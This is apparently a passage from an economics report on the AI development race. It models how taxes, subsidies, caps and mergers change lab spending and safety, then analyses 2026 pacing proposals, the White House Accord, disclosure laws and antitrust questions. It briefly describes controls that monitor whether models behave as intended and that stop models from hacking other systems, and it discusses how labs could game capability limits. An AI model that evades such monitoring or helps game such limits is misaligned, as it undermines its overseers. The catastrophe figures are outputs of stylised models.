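The calculations so far treat compute as worthless except for winning. If half of what a lab spends on compute comes back from customers whether it wins or loses, each dollar puts only 50 cents at risk. Two labs with prizes of 600 then buy 1,200 of compute in the all-pay auction.

A 25% tax would raise the amount at risk from 50 to 75 cents per dollar of compute. Purchases would fall to 800, a drop of a third instead of a fifth. Total outlay including the tax would fall from 1,200 to 1,000, so Kaplan and Wettstein's result that outlay stays constant no longer holds. The harm from the tax is also clearer, because customers lose a third of the services they were buying.

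The effect of a cap also changes. With prizes of 1,000 and 600, the two labs would spend 960 in total without a cap, and a cap of 290 per lab would lower this to 580 instead of raising it. Only caps between 480 and 600 would increase spending. So a regulator would need to know how much of the labs' compute pays for itself before choosing a cap.

### Cheaper compute and safety

Lower spending on the race does not necessarily mean more safety, because a lab with less compute might also cut its safety research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. In the model, a lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so luck affects who wins, and a disaster harms every lab.

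The effect of compute prices depends on how fast each kind of research improves with more compute, and on how much harder a better model is to make safe. Let α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to compute, and let θ (theta) be the percentage by which the odds of avoiding a disaster fall when performance rises by 1%. If labs are identical, dearer compute improves safety only when

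θ > α/β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling both kinds of research lowers a lab's odds of avoiding a disaster by 16%. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises them by 19%. A compute tax would therefore make labs safer if θ is 1.5 and less safe if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models.

Jensen and colleagues also tested subsidies for a single lab. A very large subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. The result for large subsidies doesn't strictly hold if labs value performance for its own sake, since the favoured lab would want to keep advancing even without rivals.

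Helping the more careful lab does not always make everyone safer. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more worried lab improves safety when it thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival thinks, but often backfires when they disagree only a little. Helping a lab that expects a disaster to harm it more can also backfire, because its less cautious rival cuts safety to keep up. For many of the values they tried, Jensen and colleagues found it safer to subsidise the less cautious lab, which then had less reason to cut safety.

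They checked these claims by computer for many sets of values but did not prove them. The model also has a fixed set of labs, so it leaves out entry and exit, one of the main ways a subsidy could change the race.

### Subsidies and exit payments in a war of attrition

The table shows how four changes would affect the earlier war of attrition, in which two equal labs each spend 100 a year competing for a prize of 600 and choose at random when to quit.

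| Rule | Average length | Racing cost | Government's net cost | Labs' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 years | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% tax on racing | 2.4 years | 480 | −120 | 0 |
| Government pays half of both labs' costs | 6 years | 1,200 | 600 | 0 |
| Government pays 200 to the lab that quits | 2 years | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Winner pays 200 to the lab that quits | 1 year | 200 | 0 | 400 |

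The subsidy halves each lab's cost of waiting, which doubles the length of the contest. The labs gain nothing from the subsidy. The tax and a payment from winner to loser each have the same effect on racing as in the all-pay auction. The payment leaves 400 for first place and 200 for second.

A subsidy for only one lab could shorten the fight instead. In the version where each lab has a 1% chance of being a type that never quits, paying half of one lab's costs makes its rival leave at the start 90% of the time. But subsidizing a lab that is behind can start a fight that would not otherwise have happened. If the prize is worth 1,000 to one lab and 600 to the other, the weaker lab leaves at the start 84% of the time, but this falls to 37% if its prize rises to 900.

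The prospect of a bail-out could also start a three-year fight. If both labs expect the government to keep them going, the one with less cash no longer has to leave on the first day.

Tax relief on debt may speed up exit. He and Matvos (2012), in *Debt and Creative Destruction*, point out that indebted owners gain less from winning because they must repay their lenders. Suppose each lab owes 200, which it repays only if it wins. The owners then compete for 400, and the contest lasts two years instead of three. No lab wants to weaken itself, so in the model firms borrow only if the government subsidises debt. He and Matvos apply this argument to industries in lasting decline, such as American bookshops after Amazon arrived. When a slump is temporary, debt can drive out companies that should have survived, and this danger is greater in a growing industry such as AI.

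Exit payments encourage founders to start labs, but very generous ones give owners less reason to invest in making their labs succeed. *Optimal Exit Policy with Uncertain Demand* (Bisceglia, Padilla and colleagues, 2021) found that as a company's exit value rises, its initial investment first rises and then falls.

In the war of attrition, a cap on each lab's total spending could raise or lower their combined spending, depending on the equilibrium. Vartiainen's *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions* (2007) concluded that caps can raise spending in the all-pay auction but not in the war of attrition. The claim about the war of attrition holds if both labs would otherwise randomise. With prizes of 1,000 and 600, a cap of 290 would lower average combined spending from 750 to 580 if a coin toss decided the winner once both labs reached the cap. But if the weaker lab would otherwise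 leave on the first day, the cap gives it a reason to stay, and combined spending rises from zero to 580. Che and Gale had mentioned this possibility.

### Permission to merge

If two labs in a war of attrition could merge on the first day, they would avoid the whole cost of trying to outlast each other. Competition authorities might still object, because customers would have one fewer supplier and might pay more.

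The possibility that a merger will be approved later may save nothing. Suppose two labs with prizes of 600 have a 10% chance each year of getting approval to merge, after which each would receive half the prize. This makes waiting more attractive, so each lab's quitting rate falls from 16.7% to 11.7% a year. The contest still lasts three years and costs 600 on average. Delay would fall only if the chance of approval were above one third a year. Clear rules announced in advance would therefore save more than a small chance of approval later.

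In He and Matvos's model, an outside investor who tries to end the fight by buying both companies loses money, even with no competing bidders. Each company knows its own productivity, but the buyer does not. A strong company rejects any price that would be reasonable for a weak one, so the buyer overpays for companies that were likely to leave soon.

Mergers help less in the all-pay auction. If two of three labs with equal prizes merge, the remaining two still together spend the prize's full value. In a standard Tullock contest with a prize of 600, a merger that leaves four equal labs instead of five lowers total spending only from 480 to 450. A merger that strengthens a weak lab can raise spending. If a lab with a prize of 600 joined a company whose other products would benefit from a better model, its prize might rise to 900, which would have the same effect as the subsidy for a weaker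 lab. The proposed merger of SpaceX and Tesla might do this, since Tesla could use better AI in its cars and robots.

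## The White House Accord and the pacing proposals of 2026

Taxes, caps and mergers would change what labs spend or what they can win, but in the second half of 2026 the American government and the labs mostly discussed safety checks and the speed of development.

### What the six companies signed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were all five frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and their largest supplier, the chip designer Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

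The accord is one page long. In it, each company promises four layers of controls and audits, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must stop models from hacking into other systems.
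2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast a lab may develop AI, and the companies do not have to publish the audit results. The signatories allowed for the possibility of legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

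Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A lab that broke its promise would save the cost of the audits and pay no fine, though its auditor or board might object. Signing is therefore weak evidence of restraint, because a lab that planned to race could also sign.

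### What audits could achieve

Audits might push labs to do more safety research. Gan calculates that if all three racing labs in the takeoff model described earlier have to put 25% of their compute into safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. However, the labs also raise their research share from 50% to 75%.

The labs speed up because, with the extra safety research, another month of delay would remove less danger. If they had kept their research share at 50%, the model's formulas would give a probability of about 46%. By racing harder, they lose about a quarter of the improvement.

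The result is similar if audits make safety research more productive instead of increasing the amount. Suppose each month of research yields 25% more knowledge. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 63% if the research share stayed the same, but the labs speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

A common rule on speed reduces the probability far more, to 6% with the usual 5% for safety and to 4% with 25% for safety.

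The Accord sets no minimum for safety research, so these figures do not measure its effect. The 25% case is also unrealistic. The model leaves out revenue from customers, so its labs put 25% of their compute into safety and the other 75% into capability research, leaving none for customers. Real labs would probably speed up less, but they would also resist spending a quarter of their compute on safety.

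### One lab slowing down alone

A lab could instead slow down without waiting for its rivals. The table shows what happens if one of the three labs cuts its research share from 50% and the other two respond. The last row applies Gan's contest formula to the labs' arrival dates.

| Research share of the lab that slows down | 10% | 5% | 0.06% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' research share | 46% | 44% | 35% |
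| Probability of catastrophe | 68% | 65% | 57% |
| Probability if all three labs made the same cut | 52% | 40% | 6% |
| Slower lab's chance of winning the market | 19% | 14% | 1% |

A lab that almost stops its research achieves only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's payoff more than doubles because the rivals face less danger and one fewer serious competitor.

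A lab loses much less by making a smaller cut. The lab that slows to 10% ends up about as well off as if it had not slowed, because the lower risk of catastrophe makes up for its worse chance of winning. This weakens the argument that no lab can slow down alone without losing too much, at least for a lab that believes the danger is as high as 75%.

If one of N labs makes a small cut, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab would be worth without it. With three labs the threshold is 3, the value Gan assumes, so a small cut has no effect on rivals. With five labs it is 15, and if the prize is worth less than that, the others would speed up.

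### The temptation to cheat on a common rule

If every other lab obeys a common rule, a lab that secretly speeds up improves its chance of winning. How much it gains depends on how strict the rule is.

The three labs do best as a group if the rule holds them all to a research share of 0.06%. But by the model's formulas, a lab that secretly used 5% would then finish about three years ahead of the others and raise its expected payoff by about 70%. Under a looser rule of 7.7%, which delays the end of the takeoff by a year, cheating would raise a lab's payoff by at most about 7%. The looser rule is easier to sustain, but it leaves the probability of catastrophe at 47%.

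Both calculations assume that nobody detects the cheating. If rivals could detect it and speed up too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, the gain would be smaller.

### The open letter and Amodei's September call

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. By late September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

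The letter does not commit any lab to slow down. Its main effect on the contest would come from the tools, which would let labs check whether a rival had slowed down. It may also make secret racing slightly harder, since a lab would have to hide its plans from researchers who have publicly asked for pacing.

In September, Amodei called for slower development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, so the leaders of four of the five frontier labs were publicly in favour.

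If these statements were sincere, they should have increased trust, and in Fudenberg and Koh's work on stopping, greater trust can be enough to end a race. But a lab would also gain by persuading its rivals to slow down while it carried on. The leaders had not agreed on a speed or a way to verify it, so a lab could have carried on without breaking any specific promise.

### Amodei's plan for a law

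Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation instead of a voluntary slowdown and opposes a general pause. Frontier labs would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

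The evaluators would improve detection, because they could see a model long before customers or rivals did. The power to block training would increase the penalty for breaking the rules. The waiting period would directly slow developers down.

Using Gan's model, we can estimate what would happen if all three labs stopped capability research for 60 to 90 days at the start of the takeoff, while safety research continued and compute kept growing. This is stricter than Amodei's proposal, under which a lab could presumably continue its research with older models. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 72% with a 60-day wait and 70% with a 90-day one. The longer wait would delay the end of the takeoff by only about five weeks, because the labs would resume with more compute. Waiting again before each later generation would reduce the danger further.

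A lab that skipped a 90-day wait would finish five weeks before its rivals, which would raise its chance of winning from 33% to 35%. Skipping the wait would also make a catastrophe more likely. With the model's other values unchanged, a lab gains from skipping the wait if it puts the probability of catastrophe at full speed below about 50%. A lab with a higher estimate would wait even without a law, so a law would mainly affect labs with lower estimates.

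### OpenAI's limits

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

The limits would slow the labs down, but their effect on the prize depends on which labs may continue past a limit once the safeguards are ready. Suppose one lab reaches a limit four months before its rival, and proving that the safeguards work takes six months.

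If each lab can pass the limit based on its own safety evidence, the leader passes first and keeps its four-month lead. It still has a reason to reach the limit quickly, and now also a reason to finish its safety evidence quickly, through either better research or less careful tests. If the limit instead rises for everyone at once, the rival will have caught up by then, so the leader gains little by arriving early. This version is closer to a common rule, but under it each lab would prefer that another lab pay for the work on safeguards.

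In both versions, a lab that secretly passed the limit would gain a lead over rivals that stopped at it. The agreement therefore needs a reliable way to measure how capable a model is.

### Kaplan's objection to the yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a score of 8 means that the next piece of text is, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a random pick from 8 equally likely options.

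Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could get ahead while obeying the limit.

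A limit on research compute, as in Gan's model, would avoid this problem, but labs could game it too. A lab could classify a capability experiment as safety research, or run it on compute it had reported as serving customers. Inspectors would need access to the lab's records and probably to its staff.

### What the disclosure laws reveal to rivals

California and New York have already passed laws requiring some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It will require them to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE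 Act* (2026).

A rival can learn from a lab's framework which precautions the lab has promised, but not how capable its unreleased models are or how much compute goes into research. The rival would need this information to detect secret racing. Incident reports go to state officials, so they help rivals only if the details become public. The whistleblower protections may help more with detection, because an employee could report that a lab had abandoned its published precautions.

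New York's fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is small compared with the value of a lead. In Gan's model, finishing one month early improves a lab's odds enough to raise its expected value by 2.5%. That would be $35 billion for a company worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September, according to Basu.

### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to slow AI development may be illegal in the United States. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating such a slowdown, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

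AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also opposed the exemption, calling it a ruse, but suggested ways to structure safety talks between the companies.

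Contest theory partly supports this suspicion. Two equal labs in an all-pay auction expect no profit, but if they agreed to spend almost nothing and let luck decide the winner, they would keep nearly the whole prize between them. They would want this agreement even if AI were perfectly safe, so a lab's wish to coordinate does not show that it is worried about safety.

The content of an agreement is better evidence of its purpose. A limit on capability research leaves labs free to cut prices and serve more customers, unlike an agreement on prices or output. Gan thinks the law should distinguish between the two, but accepts that the model has no prices and so cannot show that an exemption would be harmless.

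Existing law may already allow some cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. The companies' regular meetings under the Accord might qualify, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites, warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing principles are enough or a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

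Amodei's November plan largely avoids the problem. If Congress set the waiting period, each lab would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

### Would the rules protect incumbents?

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the leading labs would benefit from rules they had helped design. Testing and resident evaluators take up a larger share of a small company's revenue than of OpenAI's or Google's, so the rules could keep new competitors out.

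Rules that keep newcomers out could also make the race more dangerous, because they make winning worth more. If the prize in Gan's model rises from half to three quarters of the industry's total value, racing labs increase their research share from 50% to the maximum of 95%, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81%. But keeping out a new frontier lab would also reduce the pressure to race, and a waiting period would limit speed directly. The net effect depends on how much the rules slow the leaders and how much they raise the prize.

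One answer is to exempt small developers, as New York does with its revenue threshold. But a well-funded lab could build a dangerous model before it had much revenue, so a threshold based on compute might work better.

### Foreign rivals

American labs also object that if they slowed down, Chinese companies would keep going. The Accord covers only American companies, and a law passed by Congress could not directly control research in China.

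How soon this would matter depends on the size of the American lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, only the most advanced firm's technology creates danger, so a follower adds none until it catches up. Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind and develop at top speed, while American labs slow to half that speed. The Chinese labs would catch up in a year. If they could reach only 60% of top speed, perhaps because they had fewer chips, catching up would take five years.

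This gives some support to Amodei's argument in January that restricting chip sales to China would make it easier for American labs to slow down. The lead might last longer if Chinese labs depend on copying American methods, because slower progress in America would leave them less to copy. But if every lab's AI systems are dangerous regardless of who leads, as in Gan's model, Chinese labs that kept racing would add to the danger from the start.
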